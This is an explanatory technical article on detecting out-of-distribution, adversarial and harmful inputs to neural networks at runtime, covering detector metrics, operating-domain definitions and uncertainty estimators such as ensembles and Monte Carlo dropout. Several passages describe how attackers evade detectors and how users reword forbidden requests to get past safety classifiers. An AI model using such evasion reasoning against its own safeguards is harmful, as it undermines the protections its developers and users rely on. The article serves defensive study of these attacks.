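# Detecting Novel, Adversarial and Harmful Inputs to Neural Networks at Runtime, and the Role of Uncertainty Estimation

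## What a runtime detector does and how its errors are counted

A deployed neural network returns an answer for any input it receives. A runtime detector is a second function that runs alongside the network, gives each input a score, and flags the input when the score crosses a threshold. The surrounding system can then withhold the answer or switch to a safer alternative, such as a simpler controller or a human reviewer. Researchers have built detectors for systems such as landing systems, medical image classifiers and language models. A detector may target unfamiliar inputs, manipulated inputs, or requests that the system should refuse.

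A landing system shows why a runtime detector is useful. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network that takes a crop of a camera image and returns the positions of the runway's four corners. A second program uses those positions to calculate where the aircraft is. The network divides the crop into a grid of 16 by 16 patches. For each corner, it assigns the 256 patches weights that add up to one, then returns the weighted average of the patch centres. It has no output that means "no runway", so if fog hides the runway, it still returns four positions in the usual format. Errors of more than two pixels may shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres.

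Engineers can exclude fog from the conditions a system is specified to handle. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* for their own runway finder, which is specified for clear daylight and no bad weather. But a foggy image can still arrive, so the system needs a way to detect it.

### From input to predicted class

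Much of the research concerns classifiers, networks that pick one label from a fixed list, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work. A classifier passes its input, such as an image, through a series of layers. The values of the last hidden layer are the *features*, a list of numbers that summarises the input (768 numbers in ViT-B/16, a widely used image classifier). The final layer takes weighted sums of the features to produce one number per class, called a *logit*. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

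Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. For n classes with logits z₁ to zₙ, the softmax probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose a classifier of aerial photographs has three classes, runway, road and river, and produces the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the predicted class is runway. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so 102, 101 and 100 would give the same result. Wider gaps raise the top probability quickly, to 0.993 for logits of 10, 5 and 0.

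The probabilities of the three listed classes add up to one for any photograph, even one of a cat.

### Scores, thresholds and where the signal comes from

The simplest detector uses the top softmax probability, which people usually call the network's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as the baseline that other detectors should beat. Subtract it from one and the result is a suspicion score: 0.33 for the photograph above. With a threshold of 0.50 the system would accept that answer, and with a threshold of 0.30 it would not. (Many papers orient the score the other way, so that high means trustworthy. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, for instance, accept a prediction when its score is at or above the threshold. The choice changes nothing except how easy it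 is to misread a table.)

A detector can work from the input alone, without the network's output. Dario and colleagues built one that measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in the raw image, and flags the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. Such a detector can act before the network runs, but it has no information about how well the network would perform, so it will reject some images that the network would have got right.

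Other detectors use the network's internal features and flag an input whose features differ from those of training inputs that the network handled correctly. These detectors do respond to how the network processed the input, but as Dario and colleagues point out, an alarm does not establish whether the input was unusual or the network processed an ordinary one incorrectly.

A detector can check whether the network's output makes sense, as well as its confidence. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts such a check from satellite navigation. The runway's real dimensions are known, so the program finds the aircraft position that best fits the four predicted corners and measures the remaining mismatch. In the paper's example, the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close.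 No aircraft position fits both that end and the near one, so the mismatch reveals the error. As its designers acknowledge, the check misses errors in which all the corners are wrong in a perfectly coordinated way, because some aircraft position will still fit them.

Finally, a detector can compare several inputs. A runway that disappears for one video frame and then returns is suspicious, even if each frame on its own looks fine.

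### Counting the errors

A detector can miss an input it should have flagged, or flag one that was acceptable. The *detection rate* is the share of problem inputs that it flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of acceptable inputs that it flags. Both rates depend on the threshold.

Suppose a runway network was trained on clear daylight images, and a detector gives ten new images the hypothetical scores below. Five images are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same probability distribution as the training data, and count as acceptable. The other five are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning they come from a different distribution, and are the problem inputs.

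| Image | Kind | Score | Flagged at threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | OOD | 0.95 | yes |
| No runway in view | OOD | 0.90 | yes |
| Worn markings | in-distribution | 0.75 | yes |
| Smeared lens | OOD | 0.60 | yes |
| Low sun | in-distribution | 0.45 | no |
| Distant runway | in-distribution | 0.35 | no |
| Light fog | OOD | 0.30 | no |
| Long shadows | in-distribution | 0.20 | no |
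| Unfamiliar markings | OOD | 0.10 | no |
| Clear midday | in-distribution | 0.05 | no |

At a threshold of 0.50 the detector flags three of the five OOD images, a detection rate of 60%, and one of the five in-distribution images, a false alarm rate of 20%. Lower the threshold to 0.25 and it also catches the light fog, for a detection rate of 80%, but now it rejects three good images and the false alarm rate is 60%. At 0.80 there are no false alarms, and it catches only two problem images in five. (Neither rate gives the chance that a flagged image really is a problem, which also depends on how common problem inputs are.)

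To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly use the AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen problem input scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counted as half.

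The table has 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. Heavy fog and the missing runway each outscore all five in-distribution images. The smeared lens outscores four of them, the light fog two and the unfamiliar markings one. The total is 17 of 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 17/25 = 0.68. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

The first landing network provides a real example. Its builders also cut test crops in which all four runway corners lie outside the picture, so that no correct answer exists, and trained a detector on the network's internal representation to tell these from proper crops. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.96. That is a good score, but this is probably one of the easier versions of the problem, since a missing runway is less ambiguous than one half hidden in fog.

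AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, so it may not reflect how a detector performs at the single threshold used in deployment. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compared detectors for agents that learn by trial and error. Its rankings by AUROC, by false alarm rate at a fixed threshold and by delay before detection agreed on the simpler anomalies but differed on the harder ones.

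### "FPR at 95%" and the word "positive"

The usual remedy is to report a second number, the false positive rate at 95% ("FPR at 95%"). *In or Out?* (2023) defines it, as OOD benchmarks commonly do, as the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. A lower value is better. In the terms used above, it is one minus the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 5%.

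The table has too few in-distribution images (five) to calculate FPR at 95%, but we can use it to calculate FPR at 80%. If the detector flags only scores above 0.45, it accepts four of the five in-distribution images and two of the five OOD images (the light fog and the unfamiliar markings). FPR at 80% is therefore 40%.

In "FPR at 95%", "positive" means in-distribution, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. Security engineers use "false positive" to mean a false alarm, so they may conclude from "FPR at 95%: 40%" that the detector rejects 40% of in-distribution inputs. It actually rejects 5% of them and accepts 40% of OOD inputs.

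OOD papers use "FPR at N%" in both senses. The in-distribution sense goes back at least to *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) uses the same label in the security sense, for the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches a given share of the anomalies, as does the 2026 benchmark for trial-and-error agents. On the ten images, "FPR at 80%" in the security sense is 60%, because catching four of the five OOD images means rejecting three of the five in-distribution ones. According to *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), papers that cite one another switch between the two methods without saying so. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, mixes them by naming OOD as the positive class but setting the threshold by 95% of the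 in-distribution data.

So two published values of "FPR at 95%" are comparable only if they use the same definition. AUROC does not have this problem, because its value stays the same when the positive and negative classes are swapped and the sign of the score is also reversed.

### Why confidence alone gives no assurance

The top softmax probability needs no extra computation, but there has been evidence for more than a decade that it is an unreliable measure of how far to trust the answer. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) evolved images by starting from random ones, altering them at random, keeping whichever got the highest probability for some class, and repeating. Against a network that reads handwritten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced images resembling television static that the network labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.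 A network with 1,000 classes of photographs resisted static better. After 20,000 generations its median confidence was only about 22%, though images for 45 classes still reached 99%. Images built from regular patterns fooled this network far more easily, with a median confidence of 88% after 5,000 generations. Retraining the digit network with the fooling images as a separate class did not solve the problem, because new images could still fool it even after many rounds of retraining.

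Those images came from a deliberate search, but Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that no search is needed. They fed random noise to a digit classifier, and its average confidence was 91%. They attributed much of this confidence to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a network can be almost certain about inputs unlike any it was trained on. The proof covers networks whose hidden units output zero for negative values and pass positive values on unchanged, a very common design. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input is scaled up,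 away from the origin, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gaps between the logits almost always grow in proportion to the distance, and the top probability climbs towards 1, just as it did when the logits went from 2, 1, 0 to 10, 5, 0. No threshold on the softmax output can catch such inputs. Hein and colleagues state that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and a real image cannot be scaled up for ever, but it does remove any general reason to expect low confidence on strange inputs.

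Confidence can still be a useful score, even though 91% confidence doesn't mean the network is right nine times in ten. The random noise that got 91% confidence was still distinguishable from real digits, with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits tended to get even higher confidence. But sometimes confidence also ranks inputs poorly. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave weblogs to a network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, its average confidence on the weblogs was 93%, and the AUROC was 0.61.

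Part of the reason is that the top probability leaves out a lot. It is a single number computed from hundreds of features, and Shin and Kim point out that around any given input of ViT-B/16, small changes to the features move it appreciably in only one direction out of 768. Anything unusual about the input in the other 767 directions barely affects it. The top probabilities of strong networks are also bunched close to 1. In *ADS-C* (2026), half the predictions of a classifier of small photographs had a top probability above 0.99999, so a threshold in that range has to separate numbers that differ in the sixth decimal place.

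Models that answer in words have a version of the same fault. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models described visual details of the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), two-stage training cut the rate of answers based on blank or wrong images from between 45% and 88%, depending on the model, to between 3% and 18%. Most of the remaining answers were based on real images of the right kind, but not the ones the questions were about. The trained models also declined some questions that came with the correct image.

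## How novel, manipulated and harmful inputs differ

A photograph of a foggy runway can look unlike every training image and fall outside the conditions specified for the landing system, yet still be easy for the network to read. An engineer would establish these three facts by comparing the photograph with the training data, the written specification and that particular network's ability. To judge whether an input is manipulated or harmful, the engineer would have to consider somebody's intent in the first case and a policy in the second.

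### What each kind is relative to

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to training data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames OOD detection as a statistical test on a single input x. The null hypothesis is that x comes from the training distribution P, and the alternative is that x comes from some other distribution Q. Flagging x as OOD means rejecting the null hypothesis. This definition doesn't depend on the network's output, so two networks with the same training data have the same OOD inputs, even if only one handles them well.

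Nobody can write P down. Researchers have only samples from it, so they usually count the test images that come with the training set as in-distribution and build an OOD set some other way. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) object in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this makes the boundary subjective. When they brightened a set of small photographs in steps, their classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, with no clear point at which the photographs became OOD. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible when P and Q overlap, so some inputs would stay undecidable even if both distributions were fully known.

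An input violates the ODD when it falls outside a specification that people have written. The ODD concept comes from the car industry. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, adapted it in its guidance on machine learning, which separates the operating conditions of the whole system from the ODD of the learned component inside it. The component's ODD can include things a pilot would not list, such as the camera's contrast or blur from vibration. Its weather limits can also be stricter than the system's, so an aircraft may be flying in permitted weather while its network is outside its ODD. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) contrasts the ODD with the real conditions a system may meet, which nobody can specify completely. The designers have to make sure that the system switches off outside the ODD.

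Model scope is relative to one network. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Here Ω is an oracle that always gives the right answer. Retraining the network changes its scope, even if the data and the specification stay the same. A deployed system has no access to Ω, so a detector can only estimate whether an input is in scope. Even in-distribution inputs can be out of scope. One of their classifiers misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on.

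Valentin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" differently, to describe an image for which the network's internal features lack the structure the task needs, such as runway edges and markings. Their definition concerns how the network reaches its answer. From here on, model scope refers to whether the answer is correct, so a lucky guess could be in scope by this definition but out of scope by theirs.

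Manipulation is relative to an attacker's intent and a target network. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the usual formula for an adversarial example x′ made from an ordinary input x:

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The attacker adds a change δ whose size, measured by some norm, stays below a limit ε, and the network's answer changes. The f in the formula matters, because a change calculated against one network may do nothing to another. (Attackers who cannot inspect their target often build the change against a substitute network and hope that it transfers.)

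Intent doesn't appear in the formula, and some researchers leave it out of the concept too. Karunanayake and colleagues describe the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016, in which, by their account, the vision system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They call this a "natural adversarial example". Nobody had painted the trailer to fool a car, so under the definition used here it was an error without an attacker. The distinction affects what engineers should expect next, because only an attacker would adapt to their defences.

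Whether an input is harmful depends on the policy applied to it. A hospital might let its own assistant answer a question about a poison that a public chatbot must refuse, even if both use the same model and the question is worded identically. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats harmful use of a generative model's capabilities as a separate challenge from attacks that make a model malfunction. It adds that the two overlap once developers add protections against misuse, because attackers then have a reason to attack those protections.

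### One diagram for specification, data and model

In April 2026 Dario and colleagues drew the ODD, the training distribution and the model scope in one diagram, with the in-distribution region inside the ODD. The model scope overlaps the in-distribution region and extends into the rest of the ODD, because a network can often handle some inputs unlike its training data. They use the diagram to distinguish three kinds of threat, each with its own monitor (their word for a detector).

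- An ODD violation falls outside the specification. An ODD monitor checks written rules, often with extra sensors such as GPS, because a photograph may not reveal where the aircraft is.
- An OOD threat falls inside the specification but outside the training distribution, usually because the training data did not cover everything that the engineers specified. An OOD monitor compares the raw input, or data recorded with it, with the training set.
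- An in-distribution error resembles the training data, and the network gets it wrong anyway. An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs of failure in the network's features or output.

This relabels much of the field. Detectors that use features or softmax confidence are mostly called "OOD detectors" in the literature, but here they become model-scope monitors.

The nesting is partly a drawing convention. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the ODD and the training distribution could in theory be unrelated, but they put one inside the other because engineers normally collect training data to match a specification. In their own runway dataset, however, only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64%) met the ODD's limits on position and angle, and they had to discard the rest for the nesting to hold.

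The written ODD excludes fog, so a foggy image should count as an ODD violation. But the dataset doesn't record weather, so the ODD monitor checks only the aircraft's position and angle, and the OOD monitor has to handle fog. Which monitor handles an input can therefore depend on the available sensors as well as the definitions.

Other papers draw these distinctions differently, so a detector's name is weak evidence of what it detects. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses "OOD detection" to mean detecting that the system has left its ODD, and treats the model's poor coverage of parts of the ODD as a separate problem. For a car that can drive anywhere, the ODD is the whole world, so only the second problem remains. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) computes the ODD from sampled in-distribution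 data, which makes an ODD monitor nearly the same as an OOD monitor. *Anomalous Example Detection in Deep Learning* (2020) reserves "novel" for unfamiliar inputs that belong to the training distribution.

Even a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector misses the errors a classifier makes on in-distribution inputs. Guérin and colleagues measured how much this matters by simulating such a detector for 27 OOD sets and two network designs. They rejected exactly the images known to come from outside the in-distribution test set, then counted the classifier's remaining errors. When the OOD images showed new classes, the detector caught less than 93% of the errors in the median case. With altered or adversarial images, it caught a smaller share still. The exact figures depend on the mixture of images. Adding more images of new classes would raise the 93%, but it couldn't reach 100% as long as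 the classifier made any errors on in-distribution images.

### Changed appearance and new classes

The in-distribution photographs and the foggy ones both show runways. Fog is an example of *covariate shift*, in which the inputs look different but the classes and their meaning stay the same. Sayyed, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience and Security of Deep Neural Networks Against Intentional and Unintentional Perturbations*, describe it as a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, without a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input. Noise, blur, rain, a different camera or a different country can also cause it.

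*Semantic shift* occurs when inputs belong to classes that were absent from the training data. For a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, a photograph of a frog is semantically shifted. Researchers call such inputs "near" or "far" OOD, depending on how close the new class is to a known one. A wolf would be nearer than a frog, and probably harder to detect.

Whether a class is new depends on the task as well as the picture. An unfamiliar breed of dog is a new class for a network that names breeds, but not for one that separates dogs from cats. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, makes the general point that detection normally rests on a base task, whose aims also have to be considered.

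A network with no label for frogs cannot label a frog correctly, so rejecting an input from a new class (semantic shift) never discards a right answer. Rejecting an input with covariate shift may discard one, because the network could have classified it correctly. Semantic shift is the simpler case, and most OOD research focuses on it, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines OOD inputs as those outside the training categories, which excludes the foggy runway. A good published detection rate for new classes may therefore be a poor guide to how well a detector works in bad weather.

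The two shifts can be hard to tell apart. Guérin and colleagues show a photograph of a dog brightened so much that it is unclear whether the picture still shows a dog. If it doesn't, the change in appearance has also removed the image from its class.

Sayyed and colleagues also list *prior shift*, in which only the frequency of each class changes. For example, a camera moved from a city to the countryside will record more animals. A detector that scores one input at a time cannot detect this change, because each image may be ordinary and the change only appears across a run of images.

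### Where adversarial inputs belong

Dario and colleagues class adversarial attacks as in-distribution errors because they describe them as malicious inputs that mislead the network "while remaining imperceptible to humans". If a person cannot tell the altered image from the original, a check on the raw image would presumably find little, and the network's reaction is the more promising place to look, so detecting these attacks falls to the model-scope monitor.

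This differs from the earlier view of Guérin and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2026 framework. They had listed adversarial attacks as one of three kinds of OOD input, alongside new classes and covariate shift. Karunanayake and colleagues count adversarial attacks as a type of covariate shift, the one closest to the training data, and distinguish them from other covariate shifts only by the attacker's malicious intent.

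The 2026 placement works best for very small changes. If an attacker changes each colour value in a photograph by at most 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, the result is probably closer to the original than one frame of a moving video is to the next. The altered photograph is then in-distribution, if that means "looks like the training data".

But whether an input is OOD depends on where it comes from, and cameras do not produce patterns calculated to mislead a particular network. In the terms of the statistical test, the altered photograph comes from a distribution Q that lies very near P. Some researchers have hypothesised that even these inputs differ measurably from natural data. If so, a sufficiently good OOD detector could find them, even when people cannot see the alteration.

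Larger changes do not fit this placement well. A printed patch stuck on an object visibly and completely changes a small part of the image. If the training images contain no such patches, the patched image is OOD under any definition. The same is true of a text prompt that ends in a string of odd characters. NIST is more careful, describing adversarial examples as "often" imperceptible.

Sayyed and colleagues list attacks that use shadows, raindrops and laser beams. A shadow is easy to see, so it fails the test of being imperceptible, but shadows are common in outdoor photographs, so the image may well be in-distribution. An attack can be visible or imperceptible, and in either case the image can be in-distribution or out-of-distribution.

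The placement therefore describes the attacks that most papers study, which keep the numerical change to the input within a small limit. Assuming it by default would be risky for a physical system, where there may be nobody watching the camera feed and the attacker has no reason to keep the change subtle. It seems better to treat manipulation as a property that an input anywhere in the diagram can have.

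### Five hard cases

The table applies the definitions to five inputs. In these examples, the runway network's training images and specification cover only clear weather, and the stop sign has been altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough that a traffic-sign classifier classifies it as a different sign.

| Input | OOD | ODD violation | Outside model scope | Adversarial | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
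| Dog shown to a car-or-truck classifier | yes, semantic shift | depends on the specification | yes | no | no |
| Foggy runway that the network still finds | yes, covariate shift | yes | no | no | no |
| Slightly altered stop sign | disputed | no | yes | yes | no |
| Novel object altered to look familiar | yes, semantic shift | depends on the specification | yes | yes | no |
| Plainly worded dangerous request | probably not | depends on the specification | no, if "correct" means accurate | no | yes |

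The dog is the standard case in OOD research, an input for which none of the classifier's labels is correct. If the system is specified for only vehicles in front of the camera, the dog also violates the specification. It is marked "no" under "adversarial" only because nobody put it there to cause an error. The same photograph, unaltered, would be an adversarial input if someone held it up to trigger a wrong answer.

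An ODD monitor should reject the image of the foggy runway, but a perfect model-scope monitor should accept it, because the two are built for different purposes. The case is plausible, since the network of Dario and colleagues still succeeded on 71–76% of artificially fogged images. If nobody has established that the network is reliable in fog, an engineer might reasonably reject all such images anyway, though the system would then discard many correct answers.

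The stop sign is marked "no" under "harmful", even though it may cause the worst accident of any input in the table, because that column covers only requests whose fulfilment would break a policy. The stop sign is not a request, and the danger comes from the network's mistake.

Karunanayake and colleagues call the altered novel object "adversarial OOD". The classifier would have mislabeled the object anyway, so the attacker alters it to fool the detector, which would otherwise have flagged it. They define a robust OOD detector as one that still tells familiar from unfamiliar inputs after any change δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. This must hold for familiar inputs too, because an attacker can also alter an ordinary input until the detector rejects it. Such a rejection doesn't produce a wrong answer, but a landing system that keeps handing control back to the pilot isn't much use.

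A harmful request differs from the other two kinds of input in that it may be neither unfamiliar to the model nor likely to cause an error. If someone asks a chatbot in clear English how to make a weapon, the wording resembles ordinary text, and the model may understand the question and answer it accurately. A designer could define refusal as the only correct answer, which would make a helpful answer an error and put the request outside the model scope, but that definition already assumes a policy about which requests to refuse. The detector still has to learn that policy, which is why developers train separate classifiers on examples of forbidden requests. If the user disguises the request to get past such a classifier, it becomes adversarial as well as harmful.

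### Sources that react to the detector

Fog does not change in response to a detector, so a detection rate measured on foggy images before deployment should hold for later images from the same source. For example, if a detector flags 950 of 1,000 foggy images sampled independently from one airport's winter, the usual 95% confidence interval for its detection rate on that airport's fog is about 94% to 96%.

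Detection performance measured on one source of unfamiliar images does not automatically hold for other sources. Smoke and a wet lens produce different images, and the detector might miss most of them. The "no free lunch" theorem states that no learning method succeeds on every possible problem, and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* extends it to OOD detection. The paper's positive results need assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs, such as a minimum distance from the familiar ones. Sources also drift as seasons change and cameras age, but this drift is not aimed at the detector, and engineers can collect new images and measure again.

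If an attacker faces the same detector, and we assume for simplicity that any missed image serves the attacker's purpose, the 50 missed images matter more than the 950 caught ones. An attacker who finds one of them can send it repeatedly, and the detection rate on that traffic is zero even though the detector hasn't changed. If each blind attempt has a 5% chance of getting through, the attacker needs 20 attempts on average, and the chance that at least one of 60 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. An attacker who knows how the detector works can do much better by adjusting the input to lower its score.

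For a source that does not react, the detection rate is an average over the inputs it produces, and a sample gives a good estimate of that average. Against an attacker, the worst case matters. If even one input that the attacker can make misleads the network and passes the detector, a capable attacker will eventually use it. A sample provides very little information about this worst case, because the set of possible inputs is vast and nobody has ever produced most of them.

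A detection rate for adversarial inputs therefore means little without a description of the attacker. NIST classifies attackers by their goals, their capabilities (such as altering inputs or sending queries) and their knowledge, which ranges from "black-box", where the attacker has little more than the answers to queries, to "white-box", where the attacker knows the whole system. An adaptive attacker also knows about the detector. If researchers instead test a detector on adversarial images made before it existed, they are using a fixed sample. The result predicts how well the detector will do against people who reuse old attacks, which is useful because some attackers probably do.

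Some users who make harmful requests give up after a refusal, while others reword the request until it works. A detection rate measured on a fixed list of forbidden questions applies to the first group but overstates the protection against the second.

Unfamiliar inputs can also be adversarial. Karunanayake and colleagues cite detecting new kinds of financial fraud and new malware as uses for OOD detection. These inputs differ from the training data, but people invented them, often to get past existing detectors. If a bank tests its detector on last year's new frauds, the results may not predict how well it will catch future ones, because criminals have since learned which of their schemes failed.

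## What uncertainty means for a neural network and how it is estimated

A classifier of aerial photographs might give runway and road a probability of 50% each for two reasons. The photograph may be too blurred for anyone to tell which it shows. Or it may clearly show a grass runway, but the training data contained too few of them for the network to learn to tell them from roads. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric* and the second *epistemic*. More training photographs of grass runways would reduce the epistemic uncertainty but would not make the blurred photograph easier to label.

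If a network's softmax output for a photograph is 50/50 between runway and road, that output alone cannot show whether the photograph is ambiguous or the training data was insufficient. Many methods therefore compare several networks that fit the training data about equally well. If all of them give 50/50, the photograph is probably ambiguous. If half give 99% for runway and the other half give 99% for road, the training data did not determine the answer, but more data might.

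### Splitting entropy into two parts

*Entropy* measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the labels. For a prediction that gives label y the probability p(y), it is

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where the sum runs over all labels. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits. A prediction that puts everything on one label has an entropy of 0, a 50/50 prediction has 1 bit, and an even spread over ten labels has 3.32 bits.

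To bring in several networks, let x be the input, y its unknown label, D the training data and θ one possible setting of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Bayesian statistics gives each setting a probability p(θ | D), called the *posterior*, which depends on how well the setting fits the data and on any prior preference for some settings over others. Averaging the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior, gives the predictive distribution p(y | x, D). Its entropy splits exactly into two terms:

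H[y | x, D] = E_θ[ H[y | x, θ] ] + I(y; θ | x, D)

The left side is the *predictive entropy*, or total uncertainty. E_θ[ H[y | x, θ] ] is the *expected entropy*, which is the entropy of each network's prediction averaged over the posterior, and it represents the aleatoric part. I(y; θ | x, D) is the *mutual information* between the label and the parameters, and it represents the epistemic part. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) explains it as the amount we would learn about the parameters from being told the label of x. If every plausible network makes the same prediction, learning the label would not change how plausible each one is, so the mutual information is zero.

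In practice, researchers replace the posterior with a limited number of equally weighted networks, called an *ensemble*. The mutual information is then the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. The table gives the results in bits for three ensembles of two members, each predicting runway or road.

| Ensemble | Member A | Member B | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
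|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both undecided | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Contradictory | 99/1 | 1/99 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Both confident | 99/1 | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The entropy of a 99/1 prediction is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. Both members of the contradictory ensemble have that entropy, but their average prediction is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The difference of 0.92 bits is the mutual information. The undecided ensemble also has a total entropy of 1 bit, so the total alone could not distinguish the two.

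The confident ensemble has almost no uncertainty of either kind, which is what we'd want for a clear photograph of a runway. But the same numbers would appear if both members mistook a canal for a runway, because they had both learned to label any long grey strip that way. Smith and Gal point out that neither term can be negative, so the mutual information can never exceed the predictive entropy. Any input that gets a confident average prediction therefore gets a low epistemic uncertainty too, right or wrong. (An attacker who pushes the confidence up pushes the epistemic uncertainty down as a side effect.)

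### The main estimators and what they cost

A modern network has millions of parameters or more, and nobody can calculate its posterior exactly. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys the approximations, which differ mainly in how many times a network has to run for each input.

*Monte Carlo dropout* uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of hidden units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally disable dropout after training, but for this method they leave it on, run the same input through the network T times with different units switched off, and average the T softmax outputs. The entropy of that average is the predictive entropy, and subtracting the average entropy of the separate outputs gives the mutual information. The method requires only one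 stored network, and no extra training if that network already uses dropout, but it takes T runs per input. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, 30 runs in sequence take 300 milliseconds, which may be too slow for a landing aircraft. The T runs also tend to make the same mistakes, because they all use parts of one trained network. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

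A *deep ensemble* consists of M networks trained separately on the same data, each from different random starting parameters. The system runs all of them and averages their outputs. An ensemble needs M times the training, storage and computation of one network. Ensembles commonly have five members, and adding more helps little. The usual explanation for why ensembles outperform dropout is that separately trained networks settle on different solutions, while dropout only explores small variations around one. Sharing parameters between members reduces the resources needed, but can also reduce the differences between their solutions. In BatchEnsemble, the members share one set of weights, which each multiplies by a few numbers of its own, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that the members come out almost identical.

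The *last-layer Laplace approximation* takes a trained network and treats only the weights of its final layer as uncertain. Training has brought these weights to a low point of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, and the approximation fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on that point. The distribution is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply, because the data determine the weights well there, and wide where the loss is nearly flat, because many values fit about equally well. At runtime the network calculates its features once. The system then either draws many sets of final-layer weights and averages the resulting predictions, or uses a formula that approximates the average directly. Because the final layer is small, both methods need only about as much computation as a single run.

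Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2020 result by Kristiadi and colleagues that even this minimal treatment reduces the overconfidence of the networks in Hein and colleagues' proof. But the treatment leaves out uncertainty about the features. If the earlier layers compute the same features for a canal and a runway, every possible final layer will produce the same output for both.

*Distance-aware networks* need only one run and no sampling. Engineers train the network so that inputs far from the training data have features far from the training features, and then make uncertainty grow with that distance. SNGP, a well-known example, constrains the weights of each layer so that the features roughly preserve distances between inputs. It then replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance increases away from its training points. When the variance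 is high, SNGP shrinks the logits, which moves the probabilities closer together. Another such method, DDU, estimates how densely the training features surround the new input's features. It uses low density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty and softmax entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg rate SNGP as equal to a deep ensemble in calibration and OOD detection. But distance-aware networks need special training, and their reliability depends on the architecture and training choices.

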